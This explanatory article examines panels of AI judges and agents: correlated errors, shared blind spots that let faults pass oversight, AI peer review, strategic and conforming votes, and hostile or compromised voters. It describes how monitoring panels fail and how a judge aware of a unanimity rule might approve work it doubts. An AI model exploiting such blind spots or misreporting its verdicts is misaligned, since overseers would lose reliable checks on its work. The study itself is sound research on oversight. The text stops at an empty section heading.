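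Kohli then predicted how accurate the panel would have been if the judges had voted independently. Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into three levels of difficulty, according to how much the 100 people disagreed, and counted how often each judge gave each label at each level when a particular label was correct. A computer then drew nine separate votes for every pair from those frequencies, took the most common label, and repeated this 10,000 times. The predicted accuracy was 94%, while the panel's actual accuracy was 72.0%. The prediction was far above the judges' individual accuracy of 64% to 72%, partly because wrong votes can split between two labels.

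Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 questions. RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two AI responses, is the closest to what AI judges do in practice.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Prediction for independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
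| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first set, five judges already supplied 1.96 of the 2.18 effective votes. Removing any one of six judges made the panel slightly more accurate. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

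All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of these. Independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel was right on only 63.1% of the pairs where at least one judge dissented.

### How much of the gap is ambiguity?

Many of the sentence pairs have no clear answer. In the first set, at least 80 of the 100 people chose the same label for only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. All nine judges disagreed with the supposedly correct label on 51 pairs, but fewer than half of the people had chosen that label for 22 of them. On average, 35% of the people had given the panel's answer to these 51 pairs.

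Mistakes in an answer key can also make judges' errors look correlated, because even perfect judges would all be marked wrong on the same questions. Kohli's comparison with people has a related problem, because the people's own majority defines the correct answer. Ten people would supply an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sets with human labels, about twice as many as the AI judges.

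Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation, though. The judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clear pairs, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't come from a poll. But ambiguity does make the 22-point gap on the first set a poor guide to how much accuracy a panel loses on questions with definite answers. The 6.8-point gap on RewardBench is a better guide, although the prediction there was close to 100%, which leaves less room for a gap.

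### Better ways of combining the verdicts

Kohli also tried replacing the majority vote with more sophisticated rules. One was a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for estimating each observer's error rates without an answer key. It can start by treating the majority's answers as correct and counting how often each judge gives each wrong answer. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more influence to judges that seem reliable. It re-estimates the error rates from the new probabilities and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

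Like scoring voters by how often they agree with the majority, this method can fail badly when judges make the same mistakes. On the first set, it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than the plain vote. Its best result was on the likelier-explanation task, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% and closed about 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction. Weighting judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers made almost no difference on any task. A third rule, which accounted for correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the plain vote on the likelier-explanation task.

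Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. That is too strong, because giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and it would close 46%, 33% and 41% of the gap on the last three tasks in the table. Weights proportional to accuracy probably failed because they hardly differ. A judge that is right 84% of the time gets only a little more weight than one that is right 75% of the time. Finding the best judge requires questions with known answers, as does calculating the accuracy weights.

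### Judges that resemble the model they judge

Judges can also share errors with the models they grade. To study this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure of similarity between models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. For each multiple-choice question, they calculate the probability that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. They average this over all questions to get the observed agreement, *A*.

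They compare *A* with the agreement *C* expected by chance. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and every question has *m* options, then

C = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1),

and the similarity of the two models is

κₚ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

Two models that each give the correct option an average probability of 80% on questions with five options would agree 65% of the time by chance (C = 0.65). If they actually agree 79% of the time, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.4. A similarity of 0 means they agree as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always agree. Hard questions and popular misconceptions raise the similarity. Zinner used the same measure before adjusting for difficulty.

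Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. After accounting for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B right 67% of the time. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, with 51% right compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

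They describe this as an affinity bias, like an interviewer's preference for similar candidates. But shared mistakes alone could produce it. Suppose a judge works out its own answer and approves only answers that match it. The score it gives is then the observed agreement, which by rearranging the formula is

A = C + κₚ(1 − C).

With accuracy held constant, the score must rise with similarity, even if the judge doesn't prefer familiar writing. Hiding the author's identity or rewriting the answers in a neutral style wouldn't remove this effect.

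Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and Kim and colleagues found the same on other data. Some of that trend may come from errors in answer keys. If the trend is real, it will do the most harm where people depend most on AI judges, because the most capable models' work is the hardest for people to check.

Similarity between models also matters in training. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two differed more. A weaker model has less to teach a stronger one when their knowledge overlaps.

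### Why more judges miss the same faults

Suppose AI systems make 100 faults. Each judge catches 60 of them with 95% probability and the other 40, which are in a blind spot, with only 5% probability. On average, one judge catches 59 faults, and a majority vote of either three or 101 judges catches 60.

A judge catches a smaller share of faults if the model being judged has the same blind spot and checks its own work first. Of 100 faults, the model removes 59 and submits the other 41, of which 38 are in the blind spot. The judge then catches fewer than five of the 41, or about 12%. A judge that also catches 59% of faults in general but has different blind spots would catch about 24. A judge's overall record can therefore be a poor guide to how well it oversees a particular model. Training a model to satisfy a judge probably has a similar effect to self-checking, because it removes the faults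 that the judge can detect.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) applies similar reasoning to scientific publishing. In its model, an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer, and accepts a dissenting paper with probability *r*, whether or not the paper is right. Suppose that the AI is wrong and that each original paper is right with probability *q*. Even if nobody uses AI to write papers, most accepted papers will repeat the AI's mistake if

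r < (1 − q)/q.

With q = 0.7 and r = 0.4, correct papers that the referee accepts make up 28% of all submissions (0.7 × 0.4), and incorrect papers that it accepts make up 30%. Most published papers are therefore wrong, even though most submissions were correct.

Adding a different kind of check can help much more than adding another similar judge. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. A majority of AI judges caught 87% of the faults, a program that applied fixed rules caught 71%, and together they caught 97%. If the two methods missed faults independently, they would together catch 1 − 0.13 × 0.29, or 96%, so they seem to have missed mostly different faults. The combined check also produces the false alarms of both methods.

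Giving a reviewer new evidence can have a similar effect. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. Their system always downloads and reads the works a paper cites. It caught 46.7% of false statements about cited work in astrophysics papers, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no advantage on machine-learning papers, apparently because the models' training already covered that literature.

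A panel of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided whether each review had mentioned a planted error. The judges were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 verdicts. Their task was easier than finding the errors, because they had a description of each one.

When nobody has planted the errors, agreement between judges gives little indication of how many they all miss. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) explains the difficulty with an invented conference. Three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. To estimate how many good papers nobody nominated, look only at the accepted papers that the third reviewer passed over. The first reviewer alone nominated 30 of them, the second alone nominated 30, and both nominated six. If the first two reviewers chose independently, the number of good papers that nobody nominated would be

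30 × 30 / 6 = 150.

If the reviewers tend to miss the same papers, as AI reviewers usually do, there are more than 270 good papers. The 120 they found are therefore at most 44% of the total, and possibly as little as 13%. Experts could estimate the share directly by checking a random sample of the papers that no reviewer nominated. Similarly, faults that every judge on an AI panel missed can only be found by checking outputs the panel approved.

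### AI reviewers of conference papers

Academic conferences have begun to use AI reviewers on a large scale. The AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according to *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026).

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. But a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

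Even when pooled, the eight AI reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This doesn't mean that the AI reviews were worse, because human reviewers also often disagree with one another, and the measure doesn't count problems that only the AI reviewers noticed.

When the models read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). In a further experiment, nine AI systems acted as the official who makes the final decision. All nine contradicted the conference's real decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Part of this difference is unsurprising, since the conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews.

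Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both made the reviewers' judgements independent and improved the panel's scores. Wei and colleagues recommend using AI reviews to raise concerns, but advise against letting a panel score papers without a human involved.

King and Worthington found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. This and the previous result can both be true, because King and Worthington compared the quality of individual reviews, while the previous result concerns how much additional reviews add. An editor might reasonably replace one human review with an AI review and still gain little by adding seven more AI reviews.

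Similar reviewers are also vulnerable to the same tricks. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that AI reviewers agree too much, on individual papers and from one paper to the next, and that they can score a paper significantly higher after a language model rewrites it.

### How many judges should approve?

A majority vote treats both kinds of mistake alike. If approving a faulty output costs much more than rejecting a good one, a panel should require more approvals. Li and Hai measure the loss from a *k*-of-*n* rule, which requires at least *k* approvals from *n* judges, as

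loss = P(reject a good output) + κ × P(approve a faulty output),

where

κ = (share faulty × cost of a false approval) / (share good × cost of a false rejection).

This κ is unrelated to the similarity κₚ above. If 10% of outputs are faulty and a false approval is 90 times as bad as a false rejection, then κ = (0.1 × 90)/(0.9 × 1) = 10. Rejecting everything has a loss of 1, so a panel is worth using only if its loss is lower.

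Raising the requirement from *k* approvals to *k* + 1 changes the decision only for outputs with exactly *k* approvals. The change is worthwhile if a good output is less than κ times as likely as a faulty one to get exactly *k* approvals. Suppose the judges are independent and each approves 80% of good outputs and 20% of faulty ones. Each approval then multiplies the odds that an output is good by four, and each rejection divides them by four. In a panel of five, three approvals therefore multiply the odds by 4, four by 64 and five by 1,024. At κ = 10, the panel should require four approvals.

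The table compares this panel with one whose judges are equally accurate but have a latent correlation of 0.6.

| Approvals required | Good outputs rejected, independent | Faulty outputs approved, independent | Loss, independent | Good outputs rejected, correlated | Faulty outputs approved, correlated | Loss, correlated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.64 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 1.76 |
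| 4 of 5 | 26.3% | 0.7% | 0.33 | 26.7% | 8.7% | 1.14 |
| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.03% | 0.68 | 45.0% | 3.6% | 0.81 |

When the judges' errors are correlated, the best rule requires five approvals instead of four. A developer who assumed independence and required only four would do worse than one who rejected every output. Five approvals from the correlated panel multiply the odds by only about 15, compared with 1,024 for an independent panel. If κ is above 15, even unanimous approval by the correlated panel doesn't justify accepting an output, so the developer needs a human reviewer or a different kind of check.

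Li and Hai tested this approach on their 28 models' verdicts. They used half of the items to choose a threshold for each panel and measured the loss on the other half, for values of κ from 0.25 to 4. The average losses below are multiplied by 100.

| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| Majority | 60.25 |
| From costs and approval rates, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| From costs, approval rates and correlations | 50.77 |

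Taking costs into account produced about 82% of the improvement, and modelling correlation produced the rest. The two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, but the choice often made little difference to the loss. Li and Hai didn't test any κ above 4, so modelling correlation may matter more when false approvals are very costly, as in the invented example. Modelling correlation also made their predictions of each panel's loss much more accurate, which helps a developer decide whether to rely on the panel.

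The method needs past cases with known answers to estimate how often each judge approves good and faulty work. These rates can differ widely between judges. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026) had four models review 200 papers that leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the papers, and another did so for all of them. If acceptance required all four to approve, the second model would have blocked every paper, which a hostile judge could also do on purpose.

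Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence than approval with one dissent when judges' errors are more correlated on faulty outputs than on good ones. Suppose nine judges each independently approve 75% of good outputs. All nine approve a good output 7.5% of the time, and exactly eight approve it 22.5% of the time. Suppose also that 10% of faulty outputs fall in a blind spot shared by all nine judges, who always approve them, and that each judge independently approves other faulty outputs one time in six. All nine then approve a faulty output 10% of the time, but exactly eight almost never do. Unanimous approval is therefore slightly more likely for a faulty output than for a good one, while eight approvals out of nine are almost conclusive evidence that the output is good.

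This reversal may be rare in practice. In Li and Hai's data, open-weight models from different families were on average about as correlated on faulty items as on good ones, though individual pairs varied. Kohli's panel didn't show the reversal on the first set of sentence pairs, where unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time and eight-to-one verdicts 78.7%.

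## Voters who vote strategically

A strategic voter casts whichever vote best serves its goal. Even a voter who only wants the group to be right may do better by voting against its own judgement. A vote matters only when it is pivotal, meaning that it decides the result given the other votes. A voter who assumes that its vote is pivotal therefore assumes something about the other votes, which carry information.

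Take a jury of twelve that convicts only if all twelve vote guilty. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and each juror gets a private signal (an impression of the evidence) that is right 70% of the time. Suppose eleven jurors vote as their signals indicate, and the twelfth has a signal of innocence. If any of the eleven votes innocent, the defendant goes free whatever the twelfth juror does. The twelfth vote matters only if the other eleven all vote guilty, so the juror should vote as if they had. Eleven guilty signals multiply the odds of guilt by 7/3 eleven times, and the juror's own signal divides them by 7/3 once, which leaves

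(7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800.

Guilt is then about 4,800 times likelier than innocence, and the juror should vote guilty.

This depends on the jurors' signals being independent. If ten of the eleven had copied the eleventh, their votes would amount to a single guilty signal, and the twelfth juror's signal would cancel it.

But the jurors can't all follow this advice. If everyone votes guilty regardless of their signals, the votes carry no information about those signals, and a juror with an innocent signal should go back to voting innocent.

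### When honest voting is an equilibrium

Earlier proofs of the jury theorem assumed that people who want the right answer will vote honestly. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that honest voting is often irrational, even when all the voters want the same thing. In their model, honest voting by everyone is generally not a Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one voter could do better by changing only their own strategy.

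Under majority rule, strategic voters still follow their own signals in the simplest case, where both answers are equally likely beforehand and signals are equally reliable whichever is correct. In an odd-sized group, a vote changes the outcome only when the others split evenly. Their signals then cancel out, so the voter should follow its own. More generally, when voters are equally competent, voting by one's signal is an equilibrium exactly when the voting rule makes the best use of those signals.

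*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which majority voting fails this test. Voters must decide whether to adopt strict rules against a virus. Each gets a "high risk" signal 90% of the time if the risk is high and 40% of the time if it is low. Suppose there are eleven voters and both levels of risk are equally likely beforehand. A voter is pivotal only if the other ten signals split five to five, which is very unlikely if the risk is high. So even a pivotal voter who got a "high risk" signal should think low risk is about 60 times more likely than high risk.

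### Convicting the innocent

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, worked out how strategic jurors would vote under different rules. Under unanimity, jurors with a guilty signal vote guilty, and those with an innocent signal vote guilty with some probability σ. In equilibrium, σ makes a pivotal juror with an innocent signal exactly indifferent between the two votes. For the jury of twelve, if both kinds of wrong verdict are equally bad, this requires

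(0.3/0.7) × ((0.7 + 0.3σ) / (0.3 + 0.7σ))¹¹ = 1,

so σ is about 0.82. The table compares the resulting verdicts with those of honest jurors.

| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted | Verdicts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity, honest votes | 0.00005% | 98.6% | 50.7% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 20.7% | 47.8% | 65.8% |
| Seven of twelve, honest votes | 3.9% | 11.8% | 92.2% |

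Honest voting is an equilibrium when seven of twelve votes are enough to convict, so strategic jurors have no reason to depart from it. A unanimity rule is meant to protect the innocent, but strategic jurors convict them about five times as often under it as under the seven-of-twelve rule. Under unanimity, a jury of three convicts 14.1% of innocent defendants, and this share rises toward 22.7% as the jury grows. If conviction instead requires a fixed share of votes below 100%, the rates of convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty both approach zero as the jury grows.

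These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the two errors are equally bad. If jurors want to convict only when they are at least 90% sure, the right-hand side of the equation becomes 9. The unanimous jury of twelve then convicts about 0.5% of innocent defendants, though it acquits 86% of guilty ones.

They also depend on the signals being weak. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, allow the strength of the evidence to vary from juror to juror. If conviction takes *k* votes, the verdict depends on the juror with the *k*th strongest evidence of guilt. Under unanimity, this is the juror with the weakest evidence. A very large unanimous jury reliably reaches the right verdict only if there is no limit to how strong a juror's evidence of innocence can be. A juror who learned of an almost watertight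 alibi, for example, would vote innocent even after assuming that everyone else had voted guilty. A signal that is right 70% of the time is too weak to have this effect in a very large jury.

### The voters or the rule?

In 1998 the economist Andrew McLennan replied that strategic voters can satisfy the jury theorem whenever honest voters do. When voters share a goal, any change that helps one of them helps them all. So if a combination of strategies makes the group right as often as possible, no voter can do better by changing strategy alone, and the combination is an equilibrium. Because it is the best combination, it is also at least as accurate as honest voting.

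The unanimity rule, rather than strategic voting, accounts for most of the jury's lost accuracy. Under this rule, a jury of twelve is right 50.7% of the time if its members vote honestly and 65.8% of the time if they vote strategically. It is right 70% of the time if one juror votes by signal and the other eleven always vote guilty. No strategies can do better under unanimity without discussion, so the jury is at best as accurate as a single juror.

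McLennan's argument shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that voters will find it. If every member of the unanimous jury always votes innocent, no juror can change the verdict by voting differently, so this is also an equilibrium, even though the jurors ignore all the evidence.

Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, objected that real juries differ from the model in two ways. One is that a divided jury produces a mistrial rather than an acquittal, and the defendant may face a new jury. A juror's vote is then pivotal both when the other eleven all vote guilty and when they all vote innocent. If each juror's signal is correct 70% of the time, a juror with an innocent signal is more than twice as likely to face eleven innocent votes as eleven guilty ones. Voting honestly is therefore best if convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

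The other difference is that jurors talk. Suppose they take a straw poll before the vote. If they agree on how sure they need to be to convict, none of them gains by lying in the poll. All twelve can then vote for whichever verdict the pooled signals favour, and the unanimous jury is right 92.2% of the time, as often as under the seven-of-twelve rule. Coughlan gives general conditions under which mistrials or limited communication make honest voting an equilibrium, and shows that unanimity then produces fewer wrong verdicts than any other rule.

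The condition about agreement matters because a juror who demands more certainty than the others may hide a guilty signal in the straw poll to prevent a conviction. In Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen says that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

### Strategic voting in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory on students in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Two jars, one standing for guilt and the other for innocence, held balls of two colours in opposite proportions, 70 to 30. Students in groups of three or six each saw one ball from the same randomly chosen jar, then voted on which jar it was.

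When a guilty verdict required unanimity and the students could not talk to each other, those with an innocent signal voted guilty 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% of the time in groups of six. In equilibrium, they would do so 31% and 65% of the time. As the theory predicts, students voted against their signals more often in the larger groups. Contrary to the theory, the groups convicted the innocent less often under unanimity than under majority rule.

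A modest departure from equilibrium can have this effect because a conviction needs every vote. A group of six convicts 19% of innocent defendants if students with an innocent signal vote guilty 65% of the time, but only about 7% if they do so 48% of the time.

### Coalitions and preliminary polls

Voters can also change their strategies together. Suppose one of three voters always wants a proposal to pass, another always wants it to fail, and the third wants the right decision. If the first two vote for what they want, they cancel out and the third decides alone. If each voter's signal is right 70% of the time, the third voter makes the right decision 70% of the time, and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But if all three vote by their signals, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The third voter gains and, if the proposal is as likely to be good as bad, the others lose nothing,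 because it still passes half the time.

Han and colleagues study large groups in which neither the voters who always want acceptance nor those who always want rejection have a majority. They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which no coalition can gain more than a negligible amount by changing its votes. In any such equilibrium, the group almost certainly makes the decision most members would want if they knew the truth.

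Honest voting does not guarantee that a large group decides correctly. If 90% of voters get a favourable signal when a proposal is good and 70% get one when it is bad, a majority voting honestly will accept good and bad proposals alike. Strategic voters can correct this if those with a favourable signal vote yes only 60% of the time and everyone else votes no. A good proposal then gets 54% of the vote and a bad one gets 42%. But it is hard to see how voters who cannot talk to each other would all settle on 60%.

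*The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler solution, which is to hold a non-binding poll before the real vote. In the poll, voters whose preference depends on the truth report their signals. Everyone sees the totals, and these voters then back whichever option looks better. In the example above, a poll result near 90% would indicate that the proposal is good, and a result near 70% would indicate that it is bad. The paper proves that this behaviour is approximately an equilibrium in large groups and almost always produces the decision that an informed majority would want.

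### Language models with a shared goal

Han and colleagues also tested two-round voting in groups of 40 language-model agents deciding whether to hire a candidate. In each group, 32 agents wanted to hire only a qualified candidate, five always wanted to hire and three never did. Agents got a good impression of a qualified candidate 80% of the time and of an unqualified one 60% of the time. The table shows how often 50 groups of each kind made the right decision when the researchers told the agents these probabilities.

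| Model | One vote | Poll, then vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 48% |

Agents that voted by their impressions would make the right decision about 55% of the time, which is almost the same as R1's result with one vote. If agents with a good impression had voted yes about 70% of the time, the group would have been right nearly 80% of the time. So there is no sign that R1 agents found the strategic solution. With a poll, R1 agents were right 88% of the time, close to the roughly 90% they would have reached by using the poll's result perfectly. Voting with a poll is easier because agents only have to report honestly and respond sensibly to the total, and don't have to reason about hypothetical ties.

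Both models are old by late 2026, and stronger ones may reason about pivotal votes without help. Very few experiments on this have been published, and none of the numbers above come from testing language models under a unanimity rule, where pivotal reasoning has its largest effect.

Ai and colleagues argue in *Beyond Majority Voting* that language models have no incentive to give deliberately wrong answers when someone combines their outputs. That seems right for agents asked only for their own judgement. It is less clear for an agent that knows the voting rule and has instructions to bring about the right group decision. A judge told that an output needs unanimous approval could reason like the twelfth juror and approve work that it doubts. A developer can avoid this by asking the judge only whether the output is correct and applying the voting rule afterwards.

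### Agents with different principals

An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Agents with different principals may pursue different outcomes, so McLennan's argument no longer applies, and an agent may misreport for its principal's benefit without aiming to make the group wrong. Suppose four of nine voters back option B, four back C, and the ninth prefers A to B and B to C. Under plurality rule, the ninth should vote for B, because a vote for A would leave B and C tied. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every voting rule that can elect any of three or more options gives some voter a reason to misreport in some situation, unless the rule involves chance or lets one voter always decide the result.

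*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether models find opportunities to vote strategically. The test has 600 small elections under five voting rules. A program checks every ballot the model could cast to see whether any would give the model a better result. The paper includes baselines for the test but no results for language models.

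*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) comes closer to the case of agents with different principals. Three agents represented constituencies with different payoffs and voted on a final offer under majority rule or unanimity. In one check, a Qwen model cast all 12 pivotal ballots in its constituency's interest. But the agents knew the payoffs, so they did not need to infer anything from the other votes.

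When the truth is uncertain and two groups want opposite things, coordination within each group matters. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*, calculate how large a coalition the majority can withstand. Below that size, there is an equilibrium in which the majority almost always gets the outcome it would choose if it knew the truth. The limit stays above zero even when the majority is barely more than half. Many copies of one model working for the same principal could easily form a large coalition, so the number of agents each principal controls may matter more than the total number of agents.

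### Rewards for agreeing

An agent rewarded for matching the majority may vote against its own belief. Suppose it is 70% sure that the answer is A but expects most of the panel to fall for a misconception and vote B. It does best by voting B, whereas an agent rewarded for being right would do best by voting A. If every agent is rewarded for matching the majority, a unanimous vote for any answer is an equilibrium, even if that answer is wrong.

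There is little direct evidence of how much such rewards distort language models' votes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that prompts to seek consensus can make agents conform, and that visible votes can create similar pressure. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), ChatGPT agents trying to agree on a colour tended to follow the majority of their neighbours, but on one kind of network they reached consensus in only 18 of 30 runs. The experiment could not measure accuracy because no colour was correct.

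Models also conform without any reward for it. *POIROT* (2026) had agents vote on which part of their own system caused a failure. When the agents read each other's self-assessments before voting, unanimous votes became more common in all nine combinations of model and task. On a financial-trading task, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points with two of the models, but the changes on the other tasks were small and could be due to chance.

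An agent can conform in this way without acting strategically or changing its mind. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models and found that agents that gave in to a unanimous majority still represented the premise behind their original answer. This finding doesn't show whether an agent gave in to seek approval or because it had learned to defer to a group.

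## Voters who want the group to be wrong

An adversarial voter tries to make the group wrong, or is controlled by someone who does. This differs from a juror who votes against its own signal because only a pivotal vote matters, since that juror still wants the right verdict. An adversarial voter could be a judge whose owner wants faulty work approved, or an agent that has read a text planted to mislead it. Such voters do more harm than voters who guess, because a guess is sometimes right.

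### How many hostile voters a majority can bear

Suppose a share *f* of a large group always votes for the wrong one of two answers, and the remaining, honest voters are each independently right with probability *p*. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles at (1 − f)p. The majority is therefore almost certain to be right if

(1 − f)p > ½,

and almost certain to be wrong if (1 − f)p is below one half. Solving for *f* gives a limit of 1 − 1/(2p). If honest voters are right 80% of the time, the group can bear a hostile share of up to 37.5%. If they are right 60% of the time, it can bear only 16.7%.

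*More, better or different?* (2024) reviews versions of the jury theorem that depend on the voters' average competence, and a hostile voter counts as a zero in that average. The 37.5% is also the limit found earlier for voters who follow an opinion leader, because a voter who follows a wrong leader votes the same way as a hostile voter.

Small panels lose accuracy well before they reach the limit. The table shows a panel of nine voters in which each honest voter is right 80% of the time.

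| Hostile voters among the nine | Majority is right |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 98.0% |
| 1 | 94.4% |
| 2 | 85.2% |
| 3 | 65.5% |
| 4 | 32.8% |

With two hostile voters, at least five of the seven honest ones must be right for the majority to be right. Without the hostile pair, the seven would reach a correct majority 96.7% of the time. Three hostile voters are only a third of the panel, less than 37.5%, but they make it less accurate than a single honest voter.

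A hostile voter has to know the right answer to vote wrongly every time. If hostile voters are no better informed than honest ones, and each independently votes against its own judgement, the share of correct votes is (1 − *f*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*). For any *p* above one half, this share is above one half whenever hostile voters are a minority. The stricter formula applies to hostile voters who are well informed, or who pool what they know before voting. It also applies to an attacker who only wants a faulty program approved, since that attacker doesn't need to work out the right answer.

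The sharp limit depends on honest voters making independent errors. The next table shows how often a very large group is right when each honest voter is right 80% of the time, first with independent errors and then with a latent correlation of 0.6 in the one-factor model.

| Hostile share | Honest voters independent | Honest voters correlated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 86% |
| 10% | 100% | 83% |
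| 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 30% | 100% | 73% |
| 40% | 0% | 62% |

Hostile votes don't reduce the accuracy of a group of independent voters until they reach the limit, and then they decide every result. If the voters are correlated, each extra hostile vote makes the group less accurate. The correlated group is still right 62% of the time when 40% of its voters are hostile, because nearly all the honest voters get the easy questions right.

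Changing the voting rule is unlikely to help if nothing distinguishes the voters. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) considers rules for two candidates under which each candidate wins in half of all possible combinations of votes. Of these rules, majority rule has the fewest combinations in which an adversary could change the winner by changing *k* votes. This comparison counts every combination equally, as if each voter tossed a fair coin.

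### Agreement among machines

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s. They call a machine Byzantine if it can behave in any way, including by sending false messages, and they look for procedures that still let the other machines agree on a decision. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) recounts the classic result that a system needs at least 3*b* + 1 machines to tolerate *b* Byzantine ones, so fewer than a third can be faulty.

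An example with three machines shows why. A sender gives an order to machines A and B, which then tell each other what they received. A received "go", but B reports receiving "stop". Either B is lying, and A should obey the honest sender, or the sender gave them different orders, and A and B should at least do the same thing, but A can't tell which has happened. With a fourth machine, A could follow the majority of the reports.

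This limit does not apply to a panel whose votes go to one trusted program, because a voter then can't report different votes to different members. By coincidence, the tolerance formula also gives one third when honest voters are right 75% of the time.

The procedures also have a different goal, to make the honest machines decide the same thing. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, imagine an AI agent that has to free disk space and deletes a database's only usable backups because it misunderstands the word "active" in a folder's name. A Byzantine-tolerant system would carry out the deletion on every machine. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, give a milder example, in which four of seven agents approve a leader's mediocre answer although other agents have better ones.

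Groups of language models do not yet agree reliably, even without hostile agents. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number and asked the group to settle on one of these numbers. No number was correct, and no agent had a reason to prefer one over another. Without hostile agents, the groups succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs, and groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Just warning the larger of the two models that hostile agents might be present cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Actual hostile agents mostly prevented agreement and rarely steered the group to an invalid number. Both models were small, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better. A simple vote avoids this problem because it always produces a result, though the result may be wrong.

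*The Six Sigma Agent* treats a language model's mistakes like crashes, where 2b + 1 machines are enough to tolerate *b* failures. But a mistaken model still votes, unlike a crashed machine. A majority of 2b + 1 voters is right if at most *b* of them are wrong, and nobody can guarantee that limit for a given question when errors are correlated. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that Byzantine guarantees assume a fixed, known number of bad machines, while the share of compromised agents in a group can grow as one agent misleads the next.

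### Cheap votes and shared weaknesses

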